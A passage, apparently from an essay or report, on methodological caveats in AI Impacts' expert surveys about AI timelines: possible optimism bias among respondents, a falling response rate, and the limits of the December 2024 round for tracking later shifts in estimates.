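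The mix of respondents may have changed as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This bias cancels out between rounds only if it is equally strong in both, and it may not have been, since AI Impacts' response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

The 2024 round took place in December, so it can't show how researchers reacted to the events of 2025 and 2026. Another round with new respondents could show whether typical estimates have risen since. AI Impacts would have to resurvey earlier respondents to learn whether the researchers who now expect AI sooner are also the ones who became more worried.
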